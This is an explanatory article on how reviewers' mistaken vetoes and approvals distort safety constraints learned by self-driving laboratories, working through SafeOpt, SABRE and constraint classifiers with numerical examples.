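# Label noise in safety constraints learned from human vetoes

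## What is a learned safety constraint, and how can a human veto be wrong?

A learned safety constraint is a rule about what an automated system must not do, which the system infers from examples because nobody has written the rule down in full. In a laboratory, these examples can come from a reviewer who vetoes or approves each experiment the software proposes. A model fitted to those decisions later screens new proposals, alongside the reviewer or in the reviewer's place. Reviewers make mistakes, which enter the training data unmarked, and statisticians call these incorrect labels label noise.

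The usual setting is a self-driving laboratory, which *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (King, 2026) defines as one that selects, executes and analyses physical experiments on its own within a defined domain. In each cycle, a model predicts results, software picks the next experiment, robots carry it out, instruments measure the outcome, and the model updates. King traces the design to Eve, a robot that screened compounds for early-stage drug discovery.

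Much of laboratory safety doesn't have to be learned. In *Bayesian Optimization for Self-Driving Materials Laboratories*, Wakabayashi and Otsuka (2026) recommend applying known limits before the search starts, including instrument ranges, unsafe temperatures and impossible compositions. They reserve learning for constraints that nobody can state beforehand, and their examples are mostly about whether an experiment will work, such as whether a film will stick or a device will short. A person can also edit the constraints directly, an option that Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) include in their survey, *Agentic AI for Self-Driving Laboratories in Soft Matter*. These methods suit some hazards well, such as exceeding a reactor's maximum pressure, because the limit is a single number. But a chemist more often has to judge case by case whether a particular mix of oxidant, solvent and heating time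 could run away.

### From proposal to training label

Software searching for a higher yield in a flow reactor might propose an experiment, x, which is a list of settings such as the amount of oxidant, the solvent, a temperature of 90 °C and a reaction time of ten minutes. The settings pass a routine check against the hard limits, and the proposal goes to a chemist. The chemist suspects that the reaction could release heat faster than the reactor can remove it, and vetoes the experiment. The archive gains one row containing the settings and a 1. If the chemist had approved, the row would have ended in a 0, and the experiment would have run, with instruments measuring its yield and recording the temperature over time.

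So every row records a decision made before the experiment, and only the rows ending in 0 later get a result to compare it with. This is one-sided feedback, because a vetoed experiment never runs and nobody finds out from the reactor whether the chemist was right.

*Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017) describes an early system that learned a safety constraint from human vetoes. A human watched every frame for four and a half hours as software agents played Atari games, and blocked any action about to cause an outcome the researchers had declared catastrophic, such as losing a life on the first level of Road Runner. The team labeled each situation and proposed action as blocked or not, then trained a neural network, the Blocker, to reproduce the labels and take over from the human. In Pong and Space Invaders, where the forbidden outcomes were simple, no catastrophes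 followed. In Road Runner, the death rate fell fiftyfold, from 0.005 per frame without oversight to 0.0001.

In that scheme, Saunders and colleagues define a catastrophic action as one that the overseer deems unacceptable, so the overseer can be inattentive or inconsistent but cannot be mistaken about what counts as a catastrophe. This definition does not carry over to chemistry. A runaway reaction is dangerous whatever the chemist thinks of it, so the chemist's decision to veto or allow an experiment can be wrong.

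### The models that use the labels

A Gaussian process is a statistical model that predicts an unknown function, here perhaps the peak temperature in the reactor, at settings nobody has tried. For each setting it gives a mean and a standard deviation. It assumes that similar settings produce similar results, so its uncertainty is small near past experiments and large far away from them. Bayesian optimisation uses these predictions to choose the next experiment, balancing settings with good predicted results against settings where the predictions are uncertain.

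Safe Bayesian optimisation restricts the search to settings that are safe with high probability according to its model. These settings make up the safe set, and the search may run an experiment near the edge of the set to enlarge it. SafeOpt, one such algorithm, must start from a setting already known to be safe, as Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) note in *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery*, a review of robotic experimentation.

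A constraint classifier predicts the label directly, without modelling the physical quantity. It uses past vetoes and approvals to estimate the probability that a new proposal would be vetoed. The classifier can be a logistic regression, a random forest, a neural network or a Gaussian process classifier. Wakabayashi and Otsuka describe two ways of using such a probability. The optimiser can multiply a candidate's expected benefit by the probability that the candidate satisfies the constraint, so a very promising candidate may still be chosen despite some doubt about its safety. Or it can discard every candidate whose probability falls below a cut-off, which they think is more appropriate where a bad experiment would be expensive, unsafe or hard to recover from. Either way, one wrong label shifts the estimate for all settings similar to the mislabelled one.

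### Where people approve experiments today

The chemist in the example judged a single proposal. Current systems request approval at several levels, and the level determines what a model can learn from a stored decision.

In *Principled Bayesian Optimisation in Collaboration with Human Experts* (Xu, Adachi and colleagues, 2024), the algorithm picks a candidate, decides whether it needs the expert's opinion, and generates a different candidate if the expert rejects the first. Yu, Tutunov and colleagues (2026) give a similar procedure in their tutorial, *Efficient and Principled Scientific Discovery through Bayesian Optimization*, where an expert selects or rejects the optimiser's suggestions. This arrangement is the most convenient for collecting labels because each decision attaches to one experiment. However, Xu and colleagues use "reject" to mean that a point is not worth sampling. A chemist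 who turns down a dull experiment has expressed no view of its danger, so if a laboratory files such rejections together with safety vetoes, some of its labels will be wrong.

Other systems request approval once for a whole campaign. In *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap* (Liu, Isbrandt and colleagues, 2026), an AI agent runs an instrument that separates and identifies the compounds in a sample. Before the campaign starts, a researcher sees a card with the objective, the samples the agent may use, the method and the maximum number of injections, and clicks Approve or Deny. No further approval is required. During the trial campaign, the agent once worked for almost eight and a half hours without a message from the researcher and submitted 13 samples. As training data, the click is a single label shared by all the injections in the campaign. The label was also inexact, because the researcher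 soon raised the limit from 20 injections to 30. The interface had no way to amend an approved plan, so the researcher changed the campaign record directly.

The logs of that campaign contain a second possible source of label noise. Laboratory software refused or deferred 12 of the agent's requests, for reasons such as a full queue, a sample already queued, or another session using the instrument. Liu and colleagues state that these checks control what reaches the instrument and do not assess whether an experiment is hazardous. A script that collected refusals as examples of danger would include all 12.

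At the most detailed level, a person approves individual hardware actions. *PUDA* (Ren, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes a software layer through which AI agents operate laboratory devices. An agent can draft a protocol and then wait for approval before it sends commands that move instruments, apply voltage, heat a reactor or consume samples. *La Agente Óptima* (Möller, Bai and colleagues, 2026) connects an AI agent to a flow-chemistry platform on which a technician must certify the physical layout of the vials before any chemistry begins. This certification does not cover whether the reaction is a good idea.

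Ren and colleagues already envisage using records of human approvals, failures and recoveries to improve the models that run laboratories. In *VERID*, the system in *Semantic Representation for Agentic Self-Play in Automated Laboratories* (2026), experts review reconstructions of laboratory runs, and their corrections go directly back into the training archive. They make these corrections after the run, when there is something to examine.

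### Vetoes and failure labels

A veto is a prediction about an experiment that has not been run, while a failure label records the result of one that has. *Bayesian optimization with experimental failure for high-throughput materials growth* (2022) uses failure labels. Its classifier learns from whether each run returned a usable value, and it lowers the estimated chance of success around past failures, which steers later trials elsewhere. The estimates stay well below 1 near successes and well above 0 near failures because the fitting method is approximate.

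Failure labels can mislead too. Xu and colleagues warn in their review of robotic experimentation that a failed preparation does not prove the design was infeasible. A model that confuses failed preparations with infeasible designs learns the wrong boundary. In the chromatography campaign, for example, two of the 28 samples gave no usable data, and the agent flagged both as possible failed liquid transfers. A classifier trained naively on failures would penalize two sets of reaction conditions for what was probably a handling fault.

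A vetoed experiment is not run, so there is no outcome to misread, and the accuracy of the label depends on how good the reviewer's forecast was. Even a perfectly informed reviewer would face some uncertainty, because the settings on the form do not determine the purity of the reagents or the condition of the seals. The hazard probability, written η(x), is the true probability that experiment x is hazardous given its known settings.

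### Two errors and their rates

A false veto, also called a spurious veto, is a veto on an experiment that is in fact safe. A missed veto is an approval of an experiment that is in fact hazardous. Each has a rate:

- the false-veto rate, a, is the probability that a safe experiment draws a veto;
- the missed-veto rate, b, is the probability that a hazardous experiment gets approval.

The first rate is a fraction of the safe experiments, and the second is a fraction of the hazardous ones. Neither is the fraction of vetoes that are wrong, which someone training a model on vetoes would want to know.

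Suppose a reviewer sees 1,000 proposals, 50 of which are hazardous, and a and b are both 10%. (The 10% is a made-up figure for illustration.) The reviewer vetoes 45 of the hazardous proposals and misses 5. Of the 950 safe ones, the reviewer vetoes 95 and approves 855.

| Decision | Hazardous | Safe | Total | Share of decisions that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Veto | 45 | 95 | 140 | 68% |
| Approval | 5 | 855 | 860 | 0.6% |

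Two thirds of the vetoes are wrong, and hardly any of the approvals are, although the reviewer is exactly as reliable on safe experiments as on hazardous ones. The cause is the rarity of hazards. There are 19 safe proposals for every hazardous one, and a tenth of 950 is more than nine tenths of 50. If p stands for the fraction of proposals that are hazardous, then

share of vetoes that are wrong = a(1 − p) / [a(1 − p) + (1 − b)p].

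With the same two error rates, 10% of vetoes would be wrong if half of all proposals were hazardous, 50% if one in ten were, and 92% (99 out of 108) if one in a hundred were. The same arithmetic applies to medical screening for rare diseases.

The formula also shows that lowering the false-veto rate can reduce the share of wrong vetoes more than catching every hazard would. A reviewer who never missed a hazard would still issue 95 false vetoes against 50 correct ones, so 66% of the vetoes would be wrong instead of 68%. Reducing that share to a half requires a false-veto rate of about 4.7%, and reducing it to a tenth requires about 0.5%, or one safe proposal in 190.

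Overall accuracy is a poor measure of how well a reviewer catches hazards. The reviewer in the example labels 900 of the 1,000 proposals correctly and lets through 5 of the 50 hazards. Someone who approved everything unread would label 950 correctly but let through all 50. Although most of the reviewer's vetoes are wrong, they are still informative because 32% of the vetoed experiments are hazardous, compared with 0.6% of the approved ones.

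### Where the errors fall

The four counts don't show how the errors are spread over the possible settings. The simplest assumption is class-conditional noise, where the chance of an error depends only on whether the experiment is truly safe or hazardous. Every hazardous proposal then has the same 10% chance of going unvetoed, whatever its solvent or temperature. The 5 missed vetoes are scattered among the 45 correct ones, so a model that pools similar settings has a fair chance of correcting for them.

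Region-dependent error is concentrated in particular settings. If the 5 missed hazards all involve one solvent above one temperature, a combination no reviewer recognises as dangerous, the table does not change and the average missed-veto rate is still 10%. But the rate for that combination is 100%. The labels there are all wrong yet agree with each other, and a second reviewer with the same training would only add another wrong approval.

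Xu and colleagues' model of an expert on battery design and similar tasks allows both patterns. The probability of a "reject" depends on the expert's belief about the candidate, so a borderline case may get different answers on different days, which is noise in the ordinary sense. But the belief itself can be mistaken, and an expert who firmly holds a mistaken belief may reject the best experiment in the space almost every time. False vetoes on safety grounds can cluster in the same way. All 95 false vetoes in the running example might involve one harmless reagent with an alarming name, and the laboratory would then collect no results with that reagent.

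## What do false and missed vetoes do to safe Bayesian optimisation?

Suppose an experiment has one setting, the dose of a reagent on a scale from 0 to 10. Doses up to the true limit of 6 are safe, and higher doses are hazardous. The software is programmed to assume that a limit exists, but it has to infer the value from a chemist's vetoes and approvals. An approval at 2 implies that all smaller doses are also safe, and a veto at 9 implies that all larger doses are also hazardous, so the limit must lie between 2 and 9.

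Now the chemist makes one mistake. If the chemist misses a veto at 8, the software certifies every dose up to 8, including those from 6 to 8, which are half of the hazardous doses on the scale. If the chemist gives a false veto at 3, the software places the limit below 3 and excludes the doses from 3 to 6, which are half of the safe doses.

An approval at 5 would contradict the false veto at 3, because no limit allows 5 and forbids 3, though it wouldn't show which label is wrong. But software designed to save the chemist's time won't query 5, because it already classifies 5 as hazardous. Its next query falls between 2 and 3, where the answer is still unknown.

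The fastest search halves the remaining interval with each question, so seven questions narrow it from 10 units to less than 0.1. Suppose the first answer, at 5, is a false veto and the other six are correct. The search moves to 2.5, 3.75, 4.375 and so on. These are all safe, so the chemist approves them. The software ends with a limit just below 5 and seven labels that agree with each other. If both error rates are 10%, the chance that all seven answers are correct is 0.9⁷, or 48%.

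### SABRE and the perfect labeller

*Provable Safe Reinforcement Learning with Binary Feedback* (Bennett, Misra and Kallus, 2022) introduces SABRE, which extends this kind of search to safety rules of almost any form. SABRE is designed for reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which action to take in each situation. In the paper's running example, the owner of a cleaning robot labels actions as safe or unsafe between cleaning sessions.

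The algorithm starts with a class of candidate rules, each of which classifies every combination of situation and action as safe or unsafe. For the dose, the candidates are all the possible limits. SABRE keeps every candidate that agrees with all the labels so far, and this collection is the version space:

V(D) = {f in F : f(x) = c for every labelled example (x, c) in D},

where F is the class of candidates and D the set of labels. The program may take an action only if every surviving candidate classifies it as safe. Where the survivors differ, safety is unknown, and Bennett and colleagues call this the region of disagreement. The program learns to reach that region using only permitted actions, collects the situations it meets there, and sends them to the labeller. The new labels eliminate candidates, which shrinks the region and can permit more actions.

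Bennett and colleagues prove that SABRE never takes an unsafe action during training, with certainty rather than just high probability. The true rule starts among the candidates and agrees with every label, so it always remains a candidate. It therefore permits any action that all the remaining candidates permit. In a simulated test of 7,000 episodes, SABRE took no unsafe actions and needed labels for only about 0.2% of the situation–action pairs it encountered.

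The guarantee requires the true rule to be among the candidates and a safe fallback, such as standing still, to be known in advance. The authors call these requirements a major limitation. The guarantee also requires a perfect labeller, which they assume by defining the labeller as an oracle that returns the true answer. A single wrong label permanently removes the true rule from the version space, because further labels can only remove more candidates.

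The error may not show up as a contradiction either. When SABRE queries a point in the region of disagreement, some surviving candidates predict a veto and others an approval, so either label leaves some candidates. A contradiction can arise only because SABRE collects labels in batches. For example, the labeller might receive doses 3 and 5 together, veto 3 and approve 5, which would leave no candidates. The definition, read literally, would then permit every action because no surviving candidate forbids any, so an implementation needs a separate check for this case.

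In the dose example, safety is a simple limit, so only a missed veto creates danger, while a false veto merely wastes safe doses. With other constraints, a false veto can also create danger. Suppose a process is safe in a band exactly 4 units wide, but the band's location is unknown. The true band runs from 3 to 7, and 5 is already known to be safe. A false veto at 4 leaves only the bands that contain 5 but not 4. These all start between 4 and 5 and end between 8 and 9, so every one of them includes the range from 5 to 8. SABRE would therefore permit settings between 7 and 8, which are hazardous.

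*Activized Learning* (2011) explains that a learner allowing for wrong labels cannot discard a rule after a single mistake, because even the best rule will sometimes disagree with a label. *Adversarial Resilience against Clean-Label Attacks in Realizable and Noisy Settings* (2025) treats a threshold on an interval, which has the same form as the dose problem. Its learner collects a whole sample of labels before discarding thresholds according to how many more errors they make than the best one.

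### How SafeOpt certifies a setting

SafeOpt learns from measurements instead of yes-or-no labels. *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Gotovos and colleagues, 2015) introduced it for problems such as choosing electrical stimulation for patients with spinal cord injuries, where a bad choice can cause pain. Each setting x has an unknown score f(x) and is safe if f(x) is at least a threshold h. The original algorithm also tries to maximise this score. *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints* (2016) extends the method to safety scores separate from the one being maximised, so a laboratory could maximise yield while keeping a temperature margin above zero.

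The search begins with a seed set of settings already known to be safe. Each round then has five steps:

1. For every setting, SafeOpt forms a confidence interval that extends some number of standard deviations either side of the Gaussian process's mean. A formula in the theory sets that number, which changes from round to round.
2. SafeOpt intersects this interval with all the earlier intervals for the same setting. The lower bound ℓ(x) can therefore only rise over time, and the upper bound u(x) can only fall.
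3. The safe set grows by a Lipschitz rule, which assumes that the score changes by at most L per unit of distance. A new setting x′ qualifies if some x in the safe set satisfies ℓ(x) − L·d(x, x′) ≥ h, where d is the distance between them.
4. Within the safe set, SafeOpt picks out the expanders, which are settings where a sufficiently good measurement could certify something new. It also picks out the potential maximisers, whose upper bounds are high enough that they might be the best.
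5. It runs the expander or potential maximiser with the widest interval and updates the model with the result.

For the dose, suppose the safety score is the distance to the limit, 6 − x, and the threshold is 0. Suppose also that L is 2, which is cautious because the score changes by only 1 per unit. Repeated measurements bring the lower bound to 0.5 below the true score. At a dose of 2, the score is 4 and the lower bound is 3.5, which certifies another 1.75 units, up to 3.75. Measurements at 3.75 certify doses up to about 4.6, and measurements there extend the range to about 5.1. Each step halves the remaining distance to 5.5. The search never passes 5.5, because beyond that point the measurements cannot distinguish the score from zero.

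The reachable set in this problem is the doses up to 5.5. These are all the doses SafeOpt could certify from its seed by repeatedly applying the Lipschitz rule if it knew the scores to within ε, here 0.5. Sui and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every experiment SafeOpt runs is safe and, after enough rounds, it finds a setting within ε of the best in the reachable set. They assume, among other things, that every seed is truly safe, that the function is smooth enough for the chosen Gaussian process, and that the measurement errors are bounded and average zero.

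The guarantee is weaker in practice. The theoretically correct intervals are often so wide that they prevent exploration, and *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* (Stenger, Brunzema and colleagues, 2026) reports that most applications instead use a constant number of standard deviations, typically 2 or 3. In *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024) ran SafeOpt 10,000 times on one artificial function, with a constant of 2, well-behaved random noise and none of the labelling errors that vetoes can introduce. SafeOpt tried at least one unsafe setting in 2,862 of the runs.

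### A missed veto stays certified

SafeOpt needs a number for each experiment. The simplest way to use a reviewer's decisions is to record a fixed positive score for each approval and a fixed negative score for each veto. Suppose a laboratory records 2.5 for an approval and −2.5 for a veto, with an interval of ±0.5 around each score. Each approval then has a lower bound of 2, which certifies one more unit of dose when L = 2.

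The chemist's approvals extend the safe set from 2 to 3, then 4, and so on. The approval at 6 is correct, but it certifies doses up to 7 because the recorded score overstates the safety margin at 6. SafeOpt next proposes 7, and the chemist misses the hazard. The laboratory records 2.5 for a dose whose true score is −1, and the safe set grows to 8.

Suppose three colleagues later veto the same dose. The average recorded score at 7 falls to −1.25, and the Gaussian process's current interval drops below zero. But the lower bound that SafeOpt uses stays at 2. *Scalable Safe Exploration for Global Optimization of Dynamical Systems* (Sukhija, Turchetta and colleagues, 2022) defines this bound as the larger of the previous bound and the new one, so doses up to 8 stay in the safe set. Fiedler and colleagues' version of the algorithm defines each safe set as the previous one plus any additions, so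 no dose is ever removed.

The intersection of the old and new intervals at 7 is now empty. The published algorithm doesn't specify what to do in this case, because its probability is at most δ under the theorem's assumptions. The harm depends on what the search is trying to maximise. If safety and yield have separate scores, SafeOpt chooses its potential maximisers from the safe set by yield alone, so a dose of 7.5 with a promising yield remains eligible whatever the three vetoes did to the safety estimate.

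Missed vetoes can also enter through the seed set. SafeOpt assumes that every seed is already known to be safe, so it gives each one a lower bound of h before taking any measurements. In the running example, only 5 of the 860 approved experiments in the laboratory's archive are hazardous, but a laboratory that drew 100 seeds at random from that archive would have a 46% chance of including at least one hazard.

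A popular practical version of the algorithm can withdraw a certificate. *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints* describes it as a way to avoid specifying L, which is hard to choose well. This version drops the Lipschitz rule and the intersection of intervals, and recomputes the safe set each round as the seed set plus every setting whose current lower bound is above the threshold. After the missed veto at 7, one correct veto there would bring the average recorded score to zero and the lower bound below zero, so the certificate would be withdrawn. Seeds are never removed. Unlike the original, this version can also certify an isolated hazardous setting straight away from an old approval in the training data, because without the Lipschitz rule a setting need not be near the safe set to qualify.

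### A false veto blocks what lies beyond it

A false veto harms the search by lowering the upper bound. If the chemist wrongly vetoes dose 3, the laboratory records −2.5 and the upper bound there falls to −2. Dose 3 stops being an expander, and because upper bounds never rise in the original algorithm, later approvals can't make it one again. The Gaussian process also lowers its estimates for doses just below 3. The search can then no longer reach dose 6.

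Dose 3 itself remains in the safe set because the approval at dose 2 certified it before the chemist saw it. The same would happen after a correct veto. SafeOpt treats a veto coded this way like any other low reading, so a laboratory that wants binding vetoes has to block the vetoed settings separately.

The search can still finish normally after the false veto. SafeOpt may stop once no expander or potential maximiser has an interval wider than ε. If the theorem's assumptions hold, the setting it chooses is then within ε of the best in the reachable set. In this example it chooses a dose of 3 or less, and its output looks the same as it would if 3 were the real limit.

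With two settings, such as temperature and the amount of oxidant, the safe set can often grow around a false veto, unless the veto falls in a narrow passage. For example, a large safe region at low temperature might be connected to another at high temperature, where the yield is better, only through a thin range of oxidant concentrations. A false veto in the middle of this passage can lower the estimates across its whole width, and SafeOpt then treats the two regions as separate. In the running example, the reviewer issues 95 false vetoes. If they were scattered through the low-temperature region, most would rule out little beyond the vetoed experiments. A few in the passage could prevent SafeOpt from running any experiments in the high-temperature region.

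SafeOpt cannot cross a gap between safe regions even when all its data are correct. Sukhija and colleagues note that it can explore only the region connected to its starting point, and they encountered separate safe regions while tuning a robot arm. *Stagewise Safe Bayesian Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (2018), which presents a two-stage relative of SafeOpt, acknowledges the same difficulty when the best setting lies in a region separate from the seeds. *Collaborative Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2026), which applies safe optimisation to mobile networks, reports that a poorly chosen initial set combined with cautious exploration can leave the algorithm stuck where it began.

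Sukhija and colleagues' algorithm, GoSafeOpt, crosses such gaps by trying settings outside the safe set while monitoring the robot, and switching to a backup controller if the robot approaches danger. This might be possible for some reactors, but it doesn't help with a false veto, because the chemist forbids the experiment before there is a run to monitor.

### Why a veto is a poor substitute for a measurement

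A measured safety score shows how far a dose is from the safety threshold, as well as which side it is on. If the score falls in a straight line, and instruments measure 4 at a dose of 2 and 3 at a dose of 3, it must reach zero at a dose of 6, so two safe experiments are enough to locate the limit. Approvals at the same two doses would show only that the limit is at least 3. Bennett and colleagues illustrate this by comparing perfect binary labels with noisy measurements of a linear safety score. The measurements leave a far smaller region where safety is uncertain.

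One advantage of vetoes is that a chemist can judge a dose of 9 without anyone running it, whereas SafeOpt can learn about 9 only by extrapolating from lower doses. Vetoes can therefore supply information about the hazardous side of the boundary that measurements cannot safely provide, although that information is hard to turn into a score.

No fixed score is right for every approval. The true margin is 4 at a dose of 2 and zero at a dose of 6, but the laboratory in the example recorded 2.5 for both. A lower score would limit the overshoot. With a score of 0.7, for instance, each approval would certify only another 0.1 units, so a correct approval at 6 could extend the safe set to 6.1 at most. But extending the safe set from 2 to 6 would then take 40 approvals instead of 4. If the chemist vetoes 10% of safe doses independently, and one false veto is enough to stop the search, the chance of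 reaching 6 falls from 66% to 1.5%.

Engineers face a similar problem when a robot crashes and returns no measurement. Stenger and colleagues describe the common approach of giving every crash a fixed penalty, and warn that keeping the function smooth where crashes border on successes can take considerable expertise. The Gaussian process in *Robot Learning with Crash Constraints* (2020) doesn't need a chosen penalty. It uses the measured value of each success, while a failure only pushes the estimate to the failing side of the threshold, by an amount the model infers. Vetoes could be modelled the same way, which would remove the invented −2.5, but a false veto would still push the estimate to the failing side.

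Another option is to rank experiments instead of scoring them. *Preferential Bayesian Optimization with Crash Feedback* (Menn, Stenger and Trimpe, 2026) introduces CrashPBO, a method for tuning robots in which a person says which of two runs was better and flags any run that crashed. The algorithm then adds comparisons that rank each crash below every successful run, which reduced crashes by 63% on synthetic test functions. This design is reasonable for flags that people raise after watching the robot. But if a laboratory with 20 successful experiments on file used it for vetoes, each false veto would add 20 false comparisons.

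Veto errors also differ from the measurement noise that SafeOpt assumes. In the example, a wrong decision changes the recorded score by 5, ten times the half-width of the interval. The errors don't average to zero either. With both error rates at 10%, the recorded scores average 2 instead of 2.5 for safe experiments and −2 instead of −2.5 for hazardous ones. Collecting more decisions makes these averages more precise but doesn't remove the bias.

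One reply is to redefine f(x), the function the algorithm estimates, as the average score that reviewers' decisions would produce at x. Deviations from f(x) then average zero by definition, and they are bounded. Wachi, Hashimoto and Hashimoto (2024) take a related approach in *Long-Term Safe Reinforcement Learning with Binary Feedback*. They model the probability of a "safe" label as a smooth, increasing function of an underlying score, and assume that the label noise is independent and averages zero.

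This makes the statistics defensible, but the guarantee now applies to the reviewers' average decision rather than the hazard. If their errors are purely class-conditional, the average score has the correct sign everywhere, but in the dose example it jumps from 2 to −2 at the limit, which no finite L allows. More realistically, reviewers become gradually more likely to veto as the dose rises. The average then changes smoothly, but it crosses zero at the dose that reviewers veto half the time, which might be 5 for a cautious group and 7 for a confident one. If no reviewer recognises the danger of a particular solvent above a particular temperature, they approve every setting there. The average score is then 2.5 with no noise, and SafeOpt certifies the hazardous settings with high confidence.

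## How do wrong vetoes distort a classifier trained to predict them?

Unlike SafeOpt, a constraint classifier can learn from vetoes without anyone inventing a safety score for each decision. It estimates the probability that a reviewer would veto a proposal, which an archive of vetoes and approvals is well suited to teach it. But a laboratory wants to know the probability that an experiment is hazardous, and reviewers' errors make the two probabilities differ.

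### From hazard probability to veto probability

Suppose the errors are class-conditional, so a and b are the same for all settings. A veto on experiment x can come about in two ways. Either x is hazardous and the reviewer catches it, which has probability (1 − b)η(x), or x is safe and the reviewer vetoes it anyway, which has probability a(1 − η(x)). The sum is the veto probability:

q(x) = a + (1 − a − b)η(x).

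*Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* (2016) gives the same formula for noisy labels in general and describes the noisy probability as the true one, scaled and shifted. In the running example, where both error rates are 10%, hazard probabilities from 0% to 100% become veto probabilities from 10% to 90%.

As long as a + b is below 1, q rises whenever η rises, so sorting proposals by veto probability puts them in the same order as sorting them by hazard. *Noisy Labels for Weakly Supervised Gamma Hadron Classification* (2021), which applies this model to a problem in astronomy, concludes that the only difficulty is finding the right cut-off.

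Many classifiers use a cut-off of one half. A classifier that blocks an experiment when q exceeds 1/2 is really blocking it when

η(x) > (1/2 − a) / (1 − a − b).

| False-veto rate a | Missed-veto rate b | q if certainly safe | q if certainly hazardous | Blocks when η exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 10% | 90% | 50% |
| 5% | 30% | 5% | 70% | 69% |
| 30% | 5% | 30% | 95% | 31% |
| 5% | 60% | 5% | 40% | never blocks |
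| 60% | 5% | 60% | 95% | always blocks |

A classifier that blocks experiments it predicts are more likely than not to be vetoed will inherit the reviewers' errors. If reviewers wrongly veto 5% of safe experiments (a) and miss 30% of hazardous ones (b), the classifier lets through an experiment that has a 65% chance of being hazardous. If those rates are swapped, it blocks one that has a 65% chance of being safe. If reviewers miss more than half of all hazards, they veto even an experiment that is certain to be hazardous less than half the time, so the classifier blocks nothing. *Hypothesis Testing for Class-Conditional Label Noise* (2021) shows in a short derivation that equal error rates below one half leave the cut-off unchanged.

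Testing the classifier on more decisions by the same reviewers won't reveal the shift, because the classifier that best predicts their vetoes can still have the wrong cut-off for hazards. In the running example, a classifier that blocked exactly the 50 hazardous experiments would predict only 45 of the 140 vetoes. Conversely, *Neyman-Pearson multiclass classification under label noise via empirical likelihood* (2026) warns that models fitted to noisy labels can look much more accurate on noisy test labels than they are on clean ones.

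### Lower cut-offs

A laboratory may want a cut-off well below one half, because a missed hazard usually does more harm than a lost experiment. If the classifier blocks when q exceeds some value t, the actual cut-off on hazard probability is (t − a)/(1 − a − b). With t = 10% and perfect reviewers, the classifier blocks experiments whose hazard probability is above 10%. If reviewers miss 30% of hazards but issue no false vetoes, the cut-off rises only to 14%. If they catch every hazard but falsely veto 10% of safe experiments, it falls to zero, and the classifier blocks any experiment with a nonzero hazard probability. At low cut-offs, false vetoes can therefore shift the boundary more than missed hazards do.

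Labelling errors do not shift a cut-off set at the average, provided a + b is below 1. An experiment that is more likely than average to draw a veto is then also more likely than average to be hazardous, whatever the exact error rates. In the running example, blocking when q exceeds 14%, the overall share of vetoes, means blocking when η exceeds 5%, the overall share of hazards. Giving vetoes and approvals equal total weight in training sets the cut-off at this point. *On Symmetric Losses for Learning from Corrupted Labels* (2019) credits earlier work with the general result that minimising the average of the classifier's two error rates produces the same classifier from noisy labels as from clean ones. However, a laboratory may not want its cut-off at the average hazard rate.

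Choosing the cut-off to catch a fixed share of the vetoes can make a classifier block most safe experiments. Suppose a classifier in the running example ranks every hazardous experiment above every safe one, and the laboratory lowers the cut-off until the classifier catches 95% of the vetoes, or 133 of the 140. Only 45 of the vetoes are correct, so the classifier must also block 88 of the 95 safe experiments that reviewers vetoed. Class-conditional errors fall at random among the safe experiments, so the classifier blocks about 93% of all safe experiments.

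*Asymmetric error control under imperfect supervision* (Yao, Rava and colleagues, 2021) analyses this problem in detail. In one example, the scores of serious and harmless cases follow two overlapping bell curves, and 15% of the cases labelled serious are harmless. If the designer sets the cut-off to miss 5% of the cases labelled serious, the classifier misses only about 0.6% of the cases that are actually serious, so it is safer than intended. But it also flags 70% of the harmless cases, compared with 36% if the cut-off were set using correct labels, which makes it much less useful.

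### When the majority label is right

The shifted cut-off matters only for experiments whose hazard probability η lies between the old and new cut-offs. If the settings always determine whether an experiment is hazardous, η is either 0 or 1, so no experiment lies between them. With a = 5% and b = 30%, reviewers veto 70% of the decisions at a hazardous setting and 5% at a safe one, so the majority label is correct for both.

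*Label Noise* (Zhu, Gangrade and colleagues, 2024) proves a general version of this result. When every case clearly belongs to one of two classes, the most probable label is correct everywhere if and only if both error rates are below one half at every point. The rates may differ from each other and from point to point. The result holds in the running example even though 68% of the vetoes are wrong, because the 95 false vetoes are spread over 950 safe experiments and are a small minority of the labels at any one safe setting.

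Their experiments show how much label noise a classifier can sometimes tolerate. On a set of photographs in ten categories, where people had mislabelled 40% of the training images, a simple linear classifier reached 95.7% accuracy using features from a large vision model pretrained without labels. Zhu and colleagues estimate that the most probable human label was wrong for at most 4% of the images.

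### Few hazards, little data and rigid models

Zhu and colleagues' result concerns the labels that reviewers would give in the long run, but an archive is limited and might include a hazardous setting only a few times. If b = 30%, a majority of five independent decisions on the same hazardous experiment is wrong 16% of the time, compared with 1.7% for a majority of 25. Laboratories seldom review one experiment 25 times, so a classifier has to pool decisions on similar experiments.

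Pooling works better for safe experiments because there are more of them. Suppose the 50 hazards in the running example were of ten unrelated kinds, five of each. At b = 30%, one or two kinds would probably have mostly approvals as their training labels.

Experiments on other kinds of data have found similar results. *An Instance-Dependent Simulation Framework for Learning with Label Noise* (2021) used two image-classification tasks, one of them telling cats from dogs, and found that noisy labels did more damage as one class became rarer and the total amount of data stayed fixed. *On the intrinsic robustness to noise of some leading classifiers* (2020) cites an earlier comparison in which noise in the rarer class was much more harmful than noise in the common one. This makes sense when both classes have the same number of errors, since ten missed vetoes would mislabel a fifth of the 50 hazardous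 examples, while ten false vetoes would mislabel about 1% of the safe ones. At equal error rates, though, false vetoes would far outnumber missed ones.

A model can also be too rigid to use correct majority labels. Suppose all 50 hazards involve one solvent above 100 °C, and 30 safe proposals at the same temperatures use another. The classifier can only set a temperature limit, so it must block all 80 proposals or none. With correct labels, blocking them causes 30 errors and allowing them causes 50, so it blocks them.

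Now let a = 5% and b = 30%. On average, blocking all 80 contradicts 15 missed vetoes and 28.5 correct approvals, or 43.5 labels. Allowing all 80 contradicts 35 correct vetoes and 1.5 false ones, or 36.5 labels. The classifier that best fits the labels therefore allows all 50 hazards.

For any pair of rates a and b, allowing a hazardous experiment instead of blocking it adds 1 − 2b expected disagreements with the labels, and blocking a safe one instead of allowing it adds 1 − 2a. In this example, these values are 0.4 and 0.9. A model that cannot classify every experiment correctly will therefore make up to two errors on hazardous experiments if that avoids one on a safe experiment.

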